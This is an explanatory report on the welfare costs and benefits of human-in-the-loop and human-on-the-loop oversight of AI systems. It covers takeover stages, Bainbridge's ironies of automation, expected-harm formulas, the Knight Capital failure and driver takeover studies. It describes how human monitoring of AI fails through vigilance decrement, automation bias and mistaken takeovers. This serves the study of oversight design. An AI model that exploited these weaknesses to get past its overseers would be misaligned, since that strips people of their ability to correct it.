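# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop deployment of AI: welfare effects and the costs of intervention

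## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean, and what does an intervention cost?

In a human-in-the-loop deployment, an AI system does not act until a person has approved or made the decision. In a human-on-the-loop deployment, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If nobody can stop or correct the system while it runs, the human is out of the loop.

Human backups exist because AI systems that usually work well still sometimes fail. A self-driving car meets roadworks that its software cannot interpret, or a coding agent, a program that plans and carries out programming work over many steps, goes to delete the wrong files. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). But the person on standby spends hours watching, breaks off other work when an alarm sounds,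 and may take the blame if the rescue fails. These burdens can be greater than the harm the backup prevents.

### One car, three arrangements

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses parking a car to explain what an intervention is, and variations on this example can illustrate all three arrangements. The driver is in the loop if the car finds a gap, shows her the planned path on a screen, and waits for her to press a button before it parks. She is on the loop if the car starts parking by itself while she stands on the pavement with a stop button on her phone. If she sees a group of preschoolers coming, she can halt the car and let it carry on once they have passed. She is out of the loop if she walks off to her appointment and the car looks for a space alone. If it then rolls onto the soil around a street tree,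 she will find out later or not at all.

The first two cases differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate, without whom no decision comes out, and the person on the loop to a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise continues. A system that waits for approval and one that allows a few seconds for a veto may have nearly identical screens, but if the supervisor is away, the first waits and the second goes ahead. By this test, a mandatory sign-off puts the person in the loop even if they sign everything without thinking.

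One machine can also combine these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene.

The right arrangement for a task depends largely on how quickly decisions must be made. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend a human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend a human on the loop where people cannot decide fast enough or need not approve everything, and accept a human out of the loop where regular communication is impossible. Nearly all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to human-on-the-loop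 as confidence grows.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that inconsistent usage makes it unclear what kind of oversight people mean. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* includes people who guide, correct or decide in its definition, which covers much of what others call "on the loop". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends "the loop" to design, development and governance. The inconsistency is partly historical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the model.

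Because of this disagreement, the same setup can get different labels. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe a route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or reject. They class this as "trivial monitoring", a form of human-on-the-loop, because the driver can stop the process but cannot shape it. If the route needs her acceptance to take effect, Baum and Laux's test puts her in the loop. Their test is more useful for counting costs because it determines how often someone has to act, which is at every decision in the loop and only occasionally on the loop.

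"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe what a person can do, not how well they do it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user of an AI agent can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while barely looking at the details that need human judgment.

### What happens in a takeover

A takeover is the process by which a person takes control of a task from the system. Driving researchers, who have studied takeovers in more detail than most, divide this process into several stages, any of which can go wrong.

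In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may read or watch a video but must be ready to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes the steps of a takeover. A takeover begins when the car has a failure or reaches a situation outside the conditions it was designed for. The car then sends a takeover request and starts a fallback action such as slowing down. The driver's time budget is the time between the request and the moment the automation disengages.

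Drivers also take over unprompted. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) separates mandatory takeovers, which follow a request, from discretionary ones, which drivers start for comfort or because they prefer to drive. A more worrying reason to take over unprompted is that the system has failed without detecting it. No request comes in that case, so the driver has to notice the failure unaided.

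Next the person has to work out what is going on. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* breaks this into perceiving the warning, processing it, gaining situation awareness (understanding what is happening around the car and what it means), deciding what to do, and getting hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. Hands on the wheel are weak evidence that the driver is ready. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time to physical readiness hardly changed between scenarios, so they measure takeover time from the request to the first conscious input. Researchers usually define that input as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10%. Liang and colleagues also found that other researchers use the same terms for different intervals, so takeover times from two studies may not be comparable.

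The human's intervention is often clumsy at first. In the experiment reported in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers steering around an obstacle went through a stage of no control and then one of overshooting before they drove stably.

Finally, control goes back to the machine. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study, participants had eight seconds to respond to a request and then stayed in charge until they switched the automation on again. Herrmann regards this return of control as part of what makes something an intervention, and he wants users to be able to tell clearly whether the automation has resumed. If a driver wrongly believes the car is steering again, nobody is in control.

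Interventions outside driving go through much the same stages, but more slowly. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In their example, a radiologist notices a wrong output from a scan-reading tool, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of the present worry about people having to take over from automated systems goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, starts her argument with a designer who thinks the human operator unreliable and so automates every task he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen because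 they suit a person.

An operator who only monitors an automated plant stops practising how to control it. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and so ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

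The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over an automated plant immediately when something goes wrong has no time for this and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring a system is no easier than operating it. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, says that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. It is also odd for a firm to ask operators to check a controller that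 it installed because the controller does the job better than they do.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person. She suggests that operators control the system by hand for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine shut itself down instead of handing control to a person. This works for some plants but not for an aircraft in flight.

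This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the studies she cites have some mixed results. In one pair of results, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. She also concedes that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice. Her case is therefore strongest for rare failures in systems that otherwise run well, and it does not show that automation makes things worse overall.

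Bainbridge's operators had mostly done the job by hand before it was automated, but she worried about the next generation. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that someone who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language may never acquire the skill needed to check it.

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has settled names for several of these problems. *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as they keep watching for them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence, as when a doctor abandons a correct reading because the software disagrees. The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is that people perform worse when they take over a task they have only been watching, because they have lost track of the situation and, over time, some of their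 skill. Despite its name, this problem affects people who are *on* the loop, since someone fully out of the loop never takes over.

People can also trust a system less than its reliability deserves. Herrmann warns that this under-trust leads to needless checking and extra work, and can lead to mistaken takeovers, in which a person intervenes in a case the system would have handled correctly.

### The costs and who bears them

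Five costs belong in the account, and they land on different people.

| Cost | What it consists of | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by | Pay, time, boredom and fatigue, whether or not anything goes wrong | The firm pays the wages; the worker bears the tedium; a user who supervises bears all of it unpaid |
| Being interrupted | Other work or rest broken off, and the effort of picking it up again | User or worker |
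| Acting | Time, effort and strain, delay to the task, damage from a mistaken takeover | User or worker; also waiting customers and bystanders |
| After-effects | Stress, poor health, lost skill, absence from work | The worker first, the firm later |
| Blame | Discipline, legal liability, damaged reputation, guilt | Whoever was nominally in charge; sometimes the firm |

These are easier to model as a standby cost (*s*), which applies to every task, and an intervention cost (*k*), which applies only when somebody steps in. Over a million tasks, a small standby cost can add up to more than a handful of large intervention costs.

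Standing by is the easiest burden to overlook, because nothing visible happens. Bainbridge calls monitoring without the skill to take over one of the worst types of job, because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. She mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Interruption has a downside even if it leads to no action. According to the review *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, takeover requests may themselves increase a driver's mental load and therefore the risk of mistakes. Once a person does act, Gaube and colleagues would count as downsides the mental and physical effort, the time, the economic and reputational harm from delay, and the risk that the intervention is the wrong one.

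Engineers often define the cost of an intervention much more narrowly. In *AURA* (2026), a study of robots navigating city streets, "human cost" means the share of time under human control and the numbers of takeovers and operating actions per unit of time. These measures can move in opposite directions. When the simulated operator kept control for one to three seconds instead of releasing it at once, takeovers became less frequent but the share of time under human control rose. None of them captures whether the operator is exhausted.

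Blame can fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the human absorbs the accountability as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The faulty system, meanwhile, stays in use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Green surveyed 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people largely cannot do what such policies demand, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. With AI agents, oversight has shifted to the users. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers urge users to review outputs and check for mistakes but provide almost none of the tools for doing so.

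The cost of intervention also affects safety. In simulations from *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25, in the model's own units, cut the time the human spent in control and raised incidents from about 5.1 to 6.2 in runs that started with the AI in charge. The size of that effect is specific to the model, but the direction is plausible because people buy less supervision when it becomes more expensive.

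### Why neither profit nor the accident rate is enough

Social welfare means the benefits of a deployment minus its harms and costs, counted for everyone affected. The harms and costs include expected harm (the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes), as well as burdens such as a supervisor's back pain and a customer's lost time.

A firm's profit leaves out whatever the firm does not pay for. In an invented example, a company employs supervisors to watch its delivery robots over the last stretch to the door. It dismisses them and has customers watch the robots on an app instead, which saves it $500,000 a year. The company makes a million deliveries a year, and customers spend two minutes watching each one, or about 33,000 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $667,000. If the customers are just as good at spotting trouble and the dismissed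 supervisors find equally good work elsewhere, the accident rate stays the same and profit rises, but society is about $167,000 a year worse off.

The accident rate has the opposite flaw, because it captures some of the harm but none of the resources used to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms. That definition of effectiveness is sensible, but three full-time overseers would meet it even if together they prevented only one scratched bumper a year. The accident rate also omits the benefits people lose when a slow approval step delays a useful service.

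Even when everyone is counted, the total is hard to work out, because somebody has to put a value on boredom, fright and blame, and reasonable people will choose different figures. A total can also hide how unevenly the gains and losses are divided. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) gives the example of autonomous trucking, which may benefit some of those it affects and harm others. In the delivery example, customers lose about 67 cents of time per delivery, probably too little for any one of them to complain about, while the company sees the whole $500,000.

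## How is expected harm calculated when a person backs up the AI?

One can judge whether a human backup is worth having by comparing the average harm per task, across everyone affected, with and without the backup.

### The cost of one task

If the AI gets a task wrong with probability *p* and each failure does *L* dollars of harm, the expected harm of leaving it unsupervised is *pL* per task. For example, an AI that fails once in 1,000 tasks and does $10,000 of harm per failure has an expected harm of $10 per task.

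A supervisor catches a share *d* of those failures, which leaves *p*(1−*d*)*L*. But she will sometimes take over when the AI was right. If the chance of this is *f*, and the chance that such a mistaken takeover causes harm is *h*, her mistakes add (1−*p*)*fhL*. Having her on standby costs *s* per task, and each intervention costs *k* whether or not it was needed. The total per task is:

*p*(1−*d*)*L* + (1−*p*)*fhL* + *s* + *k*[*pd* + (1−*p*)*f*]

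This example uses invented values of *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.002, *h* = 0.05, *s* = $2 and *k* = $5. In a million tasks, the AI fails 1,000 times. The supervisor catches 800 failures and misses 200, which cost $2 million. She also takes over by mistake about 2,000 times, and about 100 of these takeovers do harm, costing another $1 million. Standing by costs $2 million, and the roughly 2,800 interventions cost $14,000. The total is about $5.01 a task, about half the cost of leaving the AI alone.

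| Case | Missed failures | Harm from mistaken takeovers | Standing by | Intervening | Total with supervisor | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.8 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.01 | $5.01 | $10.00 |
| *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.3 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.01 | $10.01 | $10.00 |
| *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.8 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.01 | $3.21 | $1.00 |
| *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.8 | $100.00 | $0.95 | $2.00 | $0.21 | $103.16 | $500.00 |

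If the supervisor catches only 30% of failures, she costs about as much as she saves. If she catches 80% but the AI becomes ten times more reliable, she costs more than three times as much as the harm she was hired to prevent. The AI alone would cause 100 accidents in a million tasks. With her supervision there would be 120, of which she missed 20 and caused 100, so supervision wouldn't be worthwhile even if she worked for free. Supervision reduces the number of harmful outcomes only if *pd* is greater than (1−*p*)*fh*, and this gets harder to satisfy as failures become rarer.

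The cost of an intervention hardly matters in this example because interventions are so rare. In the first row of the table, supervision stops being worthwhile once an intervention costs about $1,790 or standby costs about $7. The intervention cost could matter more than the standby cost in a different job, for instance if each intervention meant dealing with an injured person.

The calculation also depends on what counts as one task. If an AI agent takes ten steps and has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each, it has about a 1% chance of failing at least once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

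Systems with similar failure rates can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Both *d* and *f* can also vary for the same person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. The catch rate also tends to fall as the AI improves, so the third row of the table probably overstates the benefit of supervision.

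### Doing the task without the AI

The other alternative is to have a person do the whole job. Suppose she gets 2 tasks in 1,000 wrong, each error does the same $10,000 of harm, and her time costs $15 a task. Her work costs $35 a task, including $20 of expected harm. That is much more than the supervised AI costs in the first three rows of the table, but much less than it costs in the fourth, where the AI fails on 5% of tasks and the supervisor lets a fifth of those failures through.

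With these numbers, the person alone is cheapest if the AI fails more often than about once in 63 tasks, the AI alone is cheapest if it fails less often than about once in 2,660, and supervision is cheapest in between. That range is wide because supervising a task costs much less here than doing it. If checking took as long as doing the work, so that *s* were also $15, supervision would be cheapest only if the AI failed between about once in 105 tasks and once in 500.

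### When a correction improves on the algorithm

People who can override an algorithm improve its results only if they do better than it in the cases where they override it, so they can be useful even if they are worse on average.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses the effect of letting a human cap an algorithm's price. In its example, pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon to a petrol station manager. She knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she caps the price at $5.00. The firm uses the algorithm's price unless it exceeds the cap, in which case it uses the cap. The expected gain from the cap is the average of (loss from the algorithm's price − loss from the cap) across all cases, counting the difference as zero when the cap doesn't apply. A cap that is always above the best price can't hurt, but one below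 the best price will sometimes lower a price that was right.

Chen and colleagues calculate how accurate the human must be when an algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging *n* noisy observations with variance σ². The algorithm's mean squared error is σ²/*n*. A cap that does not depend on the data is sure to help if, in the cases where it is too low, its mean squared error is at most σ²/(2*n*). With σ = 10 and 100 observations, this guarantee requires a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.7 units in those cases. With 10,000 observations, it requires at most about 0.07. A hundred times more data does not make people's rules of thumb ten times more precise, so given enough good data the human usually adds nothing.

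This result depends on the algorithm approaching the right answer as it gets more data. Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which it doesn't: the algorithm lacks some relevant knowledge, such as a competitor's price, it uses the wrong model of demand, or its data contain errors. So a supervisor is most useful when she knows something the system doesn't. Chen and colleagues also cite field evidence that fits this. In a study by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants who changed an automated system's recommendations lowered profits overall but raised them on growing products with little sales history. And when a technical fault gave a child-welfare hotline's software wrong inputs, Fogliato and colleagues found that staff overrode it more often in the cases it had got wrong.

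More information can help an overseer catch errors, but it can also make the overseer more suspicious of correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models, rather than people, as overseers of other AI work. When the overseers saw a detailed record of how the work was done, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarms on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the detailed record is worth using only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

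Half the items in that calculation were flawed, far more than in most deployments. If the same rates held when only one item in 1,000 was flawed, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Srivastava and Sah's decomposition

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss per decision from three factors:

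P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, written *p* above. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S|H] is the average severity of the harm, or *L*. If a supervisor is the only safeguard, P(H|F,A) is 1−*d*, and the product of the three terms is the expected harm from missed failures, *p*(1−*d*)*L*.

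The split separates how often the system fails from how often a failure hurts someone. In an invented example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month, its AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures get through, for an expected loss of $1.275 million a month. If reviewers cut this share to 15%, the loss falls to $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000 a month, so the lender's net saving is $950,000 a month.

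Srivastava and Sah also derive a condition for the cheapest level of automation. A firm should automate until the next small step would add as much expected harm as it saves in running and oversight costs. For instance, let A be the level of automation, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 decisions, a share A² of failures leads to harm, each harm costs $10,000, and running and oversight costs are $8 × (1−A) per decision. The total cost per decision is 8(1−A) + 10A², which is lowest at A = 0.4. The total there is $6.40, compared with $10 at full automation and $8 with none. If harm costs twice as much, the best level drops to 0.2.

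Srivastava and Sah's proof that a point satisfying the condition is a minimum requires the probability of harm to rise at a constant or increasing rate as automation increases. They leave open whether the probability might instead follow an S-shaped curve or jump at a threshold. In either case, a point that satisfies the condition might not be the minimum.

Their first assumption is that harm requires an AI failure, so in their calculation a mistaken takeover can't hurt anyone. This probably doesn't change the answer in the credit example, where wrongly rejected applications would cancel the gain only if they cost about $980 for every application the AI had handled correctly. But the assumption matters a lot when failures are rare. In the third row of the table above, the decomposition shows supervision cutting expected harm from $1 to $0.20 a task, but expected harm actually rises to $1.20.

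They also assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. They concede this may be wrong, since a highly automated deployment might get more testing, or might meet more unusual cases because it handles more decisions. Adding a supervisor could also make developers careless. If the AI in the first row of the table failed twice as often because its developers relied on the supervisor to catch mistakes, the supervised cost would rise from $5.01 to about $7.02.

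Cutting P(F) by one percentage point prevents more harm when most failures lead to harm than when few do. So the multiplication doesn't support Srivastava and Sah's argument that firms should shift money from improving the model to improving oversight when most failures lead to harm. Their advice can still be right if the first dollars spent on oversight achieve far more than later ones, but someone would have to measure that.

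### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their method with Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that nearly exhausted its capital on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

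According to the SEC, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up on the firm's monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Technicians then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the obsolete code as well.

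The cost formula handles the harm from that last intervention badly. The intervention counts as a missed failure rather than a mistaken takeover, because the system was failing. But it also increased *L*, which the formula treats as fixed.

Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million. They set this equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost, and conclude that P(F) was about 0.98 for each software release. This method is unsound because it treats a loss that happened once as an expected loss. A firm with a 98% chance of such a failure at every release would not have survived long. The same calculation with the SEC's figure of $460 million gives an impossible probability of 102%.

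Their estimates of what better controls would have saved are also largely assumptions. They suppose that a five-minute halt and human approval of unusual orders would have let only 15% of failures through, for an expected loss of about $74 million. That figure is at least plausible, since losses building up evenly would have reached about $51 million in five minutes. But better testing, which they assume would cut P(F) to 0.1, lowers the expected loss further, to $45 million. The SEC suggests a written procedure, cheaper than either, requiring someone to double-check that the new code was on every server.

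The automation score, A, also has a problem. Srivastava and Sah define it as the highest of three scores, for who decides, how hard it is to override the system and how slowly failures come to light. A system that decides by itself scores 1 for who decides, so every human-on-the-loop deployment has A = 1, however easily a person can stop it. Yet they give Knight A = 0.9 before the extra controls and A = 0.3 after.

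### Zanardelli's simulations

*Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) simulated 86.4 million task executions to test whether adding a person to an AI system could be worse than using either one alone. A firm gives each task to a human, a machine or both. The simulation draws a random performance score between 0 and 1 from a distribution that depends on who does the task and how difficult it is. It then converts the score into output and multiplies the output by a profit margin. If performance falls too far short, the firm also pays a penalty.

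The margins were 0.4 to 0.6 for humans and 0.7 to 0.9 for machines, but 0.1 to 0.5 for the two together because the firm then pays for both. Zanardelli calculated the team's score as either the average of the human and machine scores, that average multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, or the better of the two scores multiplied by a factor in the same range. He ran 480 combinations of the numerical settings.

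On difficult tasks in his main experiment, a team with either kind of boost earned more than the human or the machine alone. A team that only averaged did worse than either alone and lost money. Full automation was generally best for tasks of low or medium difficulty.

An invented case with settings from Zanardelli's ranges shows how the result depends on the way the team's score is calculated. The human scores 0.6 on a hard task and the machine 0.4, with margins of 0.5 and 0.8, and the team's margin is 0.3. The penalty is half of any shortfall of 0.2 or more. Under one of Zanardelli's two formulas for turning performance into output, the human alone earns 0.17 and the machine alone loses 0.08. A team that scores the average of the two loses 0.10, because it pays for two workers and performs worse than the human. A team that scores 1.5 times the better score earns 0.29. At 1.5 times the average,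 it earns 0.15, slightly less than the human alone.

Much of this result comes from the set-up. The simulations averaged the human's and the machine's scores, and an average can never exceed the better of the two. The team's margin was also always lower than the machine's and usually lower than the human's. A good supervisor leaves correct outputs alone and replaces wrong ones instead of averaging her judgment with the AI's. If she watches many systems at once, she may add little to the cost of each task. The simulations therefore describe a person on standby less well than they describe two parties who make every decision together.

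Zanardelli acknowledges that his data are synthetic, that field tests have yet to confirm the results, and that he measures utility only in economic terms. But he offers a good explanation of why firms might wrongly see human-machine teams as the safe choice. In his simulations, the teams' results varied less within a given scenario, which feels safe even when the average result was a loss.

### Putting a price on injury, time and discomfort

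All of these calculations need harm in dollars. For deaths, American transport analysts follow the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, which defines the value of a statistical life as what people would together be willing to pay for safety improvements that can be expected to prevent one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $58 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the value is $5.8 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk, and it doesn't mean that a particular person's life is worth $5.8 million or that anyone would accept that sum in exchange for their life.

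The US Department of Transportation (2008) valued preventing a death at $5.8 million, though it has updated its values since. It also told analysts to repeat their calculations at $3.2 million and $8.4 million because any single figure is imprecise. The choice of figure can change whether a human backup is worth the cost. Suppose a driverless vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance per trip of killing someone, and a remote supervisor costs $4 a trip and would prevent 80% of the deaths. Her work is worth $4.64 a trip at the middle value and $6.72 at the high one, but only $2.56 at the low one, which is less than she costs.

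The calculation also needs to put a dollar value on time. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel. If a passenger values her time at $20 an hour, a three-minute wait for approval adds $1 to the cost of the trip.

Discomfort is harder to value because it has no market price. One approach is to ask how much extra pay a supervisor would need to prefer the job to a more pleasant one. If the answer is $3 an hour and she watches 30 tasks an hour, the discomfort costs 10 cents a task. An analyst should not add this to *s* if the supervisor's wage already includes it. This method also underestimates the discomfort of people who badly need work, because they will accept less extra pay for it.

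### Very large and irreversible losses

In an average, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $10. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) uses an insurance example to show that people often weigh the two differently, since many will pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The paper treats this as irrational, which is fair if the numbers already measure how bad each outcome is for the person. If they are dollars, paying can be sensible. Suppose that each doubling of someone's wealth benefits her by the same amount. She should then buy the insurance if she has $1,050, because the loss would leave her with only $50, but not if she has $10,000.

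A human backup can be worth more than the average amount it saves if it prevents many accidents from happening at once. A firm can treat ten thousand separate $10,000 accidents spread over many years as a routine expense. If one software fault causes them all in an afternoon, the firm owes $100 million, which may be more than it can pay, leaving victims uncompensated.

Rare disasters also make *L* difficult to estimate. If 999 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $460 million, the average is about $470,000. A firm that had seen only 100 such incidents would have about a 90% chance of not having seen the expensive one, and would then estimate *L* at $10,000, almost 50 times too low.

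Pausing before the AI acts is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible. If an agent moves a file to the wrong folder, putting it back may take a minute, but if it deletes the only copy, the file is lost. *Agent-Native Applications* therefore recommends that people review high-stakes or irreversible actions and let routine work proceed within set limits.

Insurance reasoning, though, supports having a supervisor only if she makes the disaster less likely. If she can cause the same disaster by taking over mistakenly, for example by shutting down a machine that is keeping a patient alive, the firm may be paying extra for a higher risk.

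## How well do drivers take over from a partly automated car?

Driving is a good test of the cost calculation because researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, and insurers and regulators record crashes. Most drivers act on a clear warning within a few seconds. It is harder to establish how well they drive after that, or how often they notice a failure that comes without a warning.

### The levels that matter

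SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The debate about human backups mostly concerns three of them.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car unprompted | Tesla Autopilot |
| 3 (conditional) | Drives itself under set conditions and watches the road | Respond to a takeover request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
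| 4 (high) | Drives itself within set limits and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing | Waymo robotaxi |

The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop for the whole journey. The driver of a Level 3 car has to act mainly on failures that the car detects. A Level 4 car does not need anyone on board to respond, although robotaxis can request remote assistance.

A car's automation level describes how the car and the driver divide the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car might go for months without a serious mistake, but its driver is still supposed to catch the next one. The United Nations rule on driver control assistance systems leaves responsibility with the driver because the systems assist with driving but don't take it over completely.

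### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

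Drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time to respond. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond, 2.69 when they had six, and 3.04 when they had seven. So a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. In experiments that directly compared drivers who were and weren't holding a device such as a phone, holding one added 1.33 seconds on average. At 130 km/h, a car covers 48 metres in that time. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few experiments tested this. The driver's age had no consistent effect.

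The type of warning makes about as much difference as the phone. Drivers who heard a sound or felt a vibration took over about 1.4 seconds sooner than those who got only a visual signal, though again this comes from a handful of experiments. Estimates vary widely on how much having a warning helps. Zhang and colleagues put the gain at 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the average takeover time, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the gain at 64.7%.

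Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that something is going to happen, and many go through several takeovers in an hour. This probably makes them faster than an ordinary driver whose car has driven itself without trouble for three months, since people were a second quicker the second time they took over.

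Real-world times are even shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded during test drives. Unlike ordinary drivers, the people at the wheel were there to watch for failures.

Average takeover times also don't show that a minority of drivers need far longer than the rest, and these slow drivers are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail like this, over a third would have too little time in a car that allowed only the average, about one in 20 would need more than 7 seconds, and about one in 125 would need more than 10.

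### Touching the wheel and driving well

In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that the 129-study analysis measured takeover time, not takeover quality. Drivers who have little time respond quickly but tend to overreact, for example by braking or swerving too hard. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as drivers get more time than they need, but get worse if the request comes much too early, because drivers may ignore it as a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer.

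Drivers take much longer to regain good control of the car than to make their first movement of the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over. That is more than ten times the average takeover time, and a car at motorway speed would travel over a kilometre in that time.

Taking over can also distract drivers from the road just when they need to understand it. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator built around a real Peugeot. A tablet showed messages about the automation and had a button for handing over control. During takeovers, drivers spent about a third less of their time looking at the scene outside than when the car was driving itself, and more than five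 times as much looking at the tablet. A windscreen display or spoken messages might reduce this problem.

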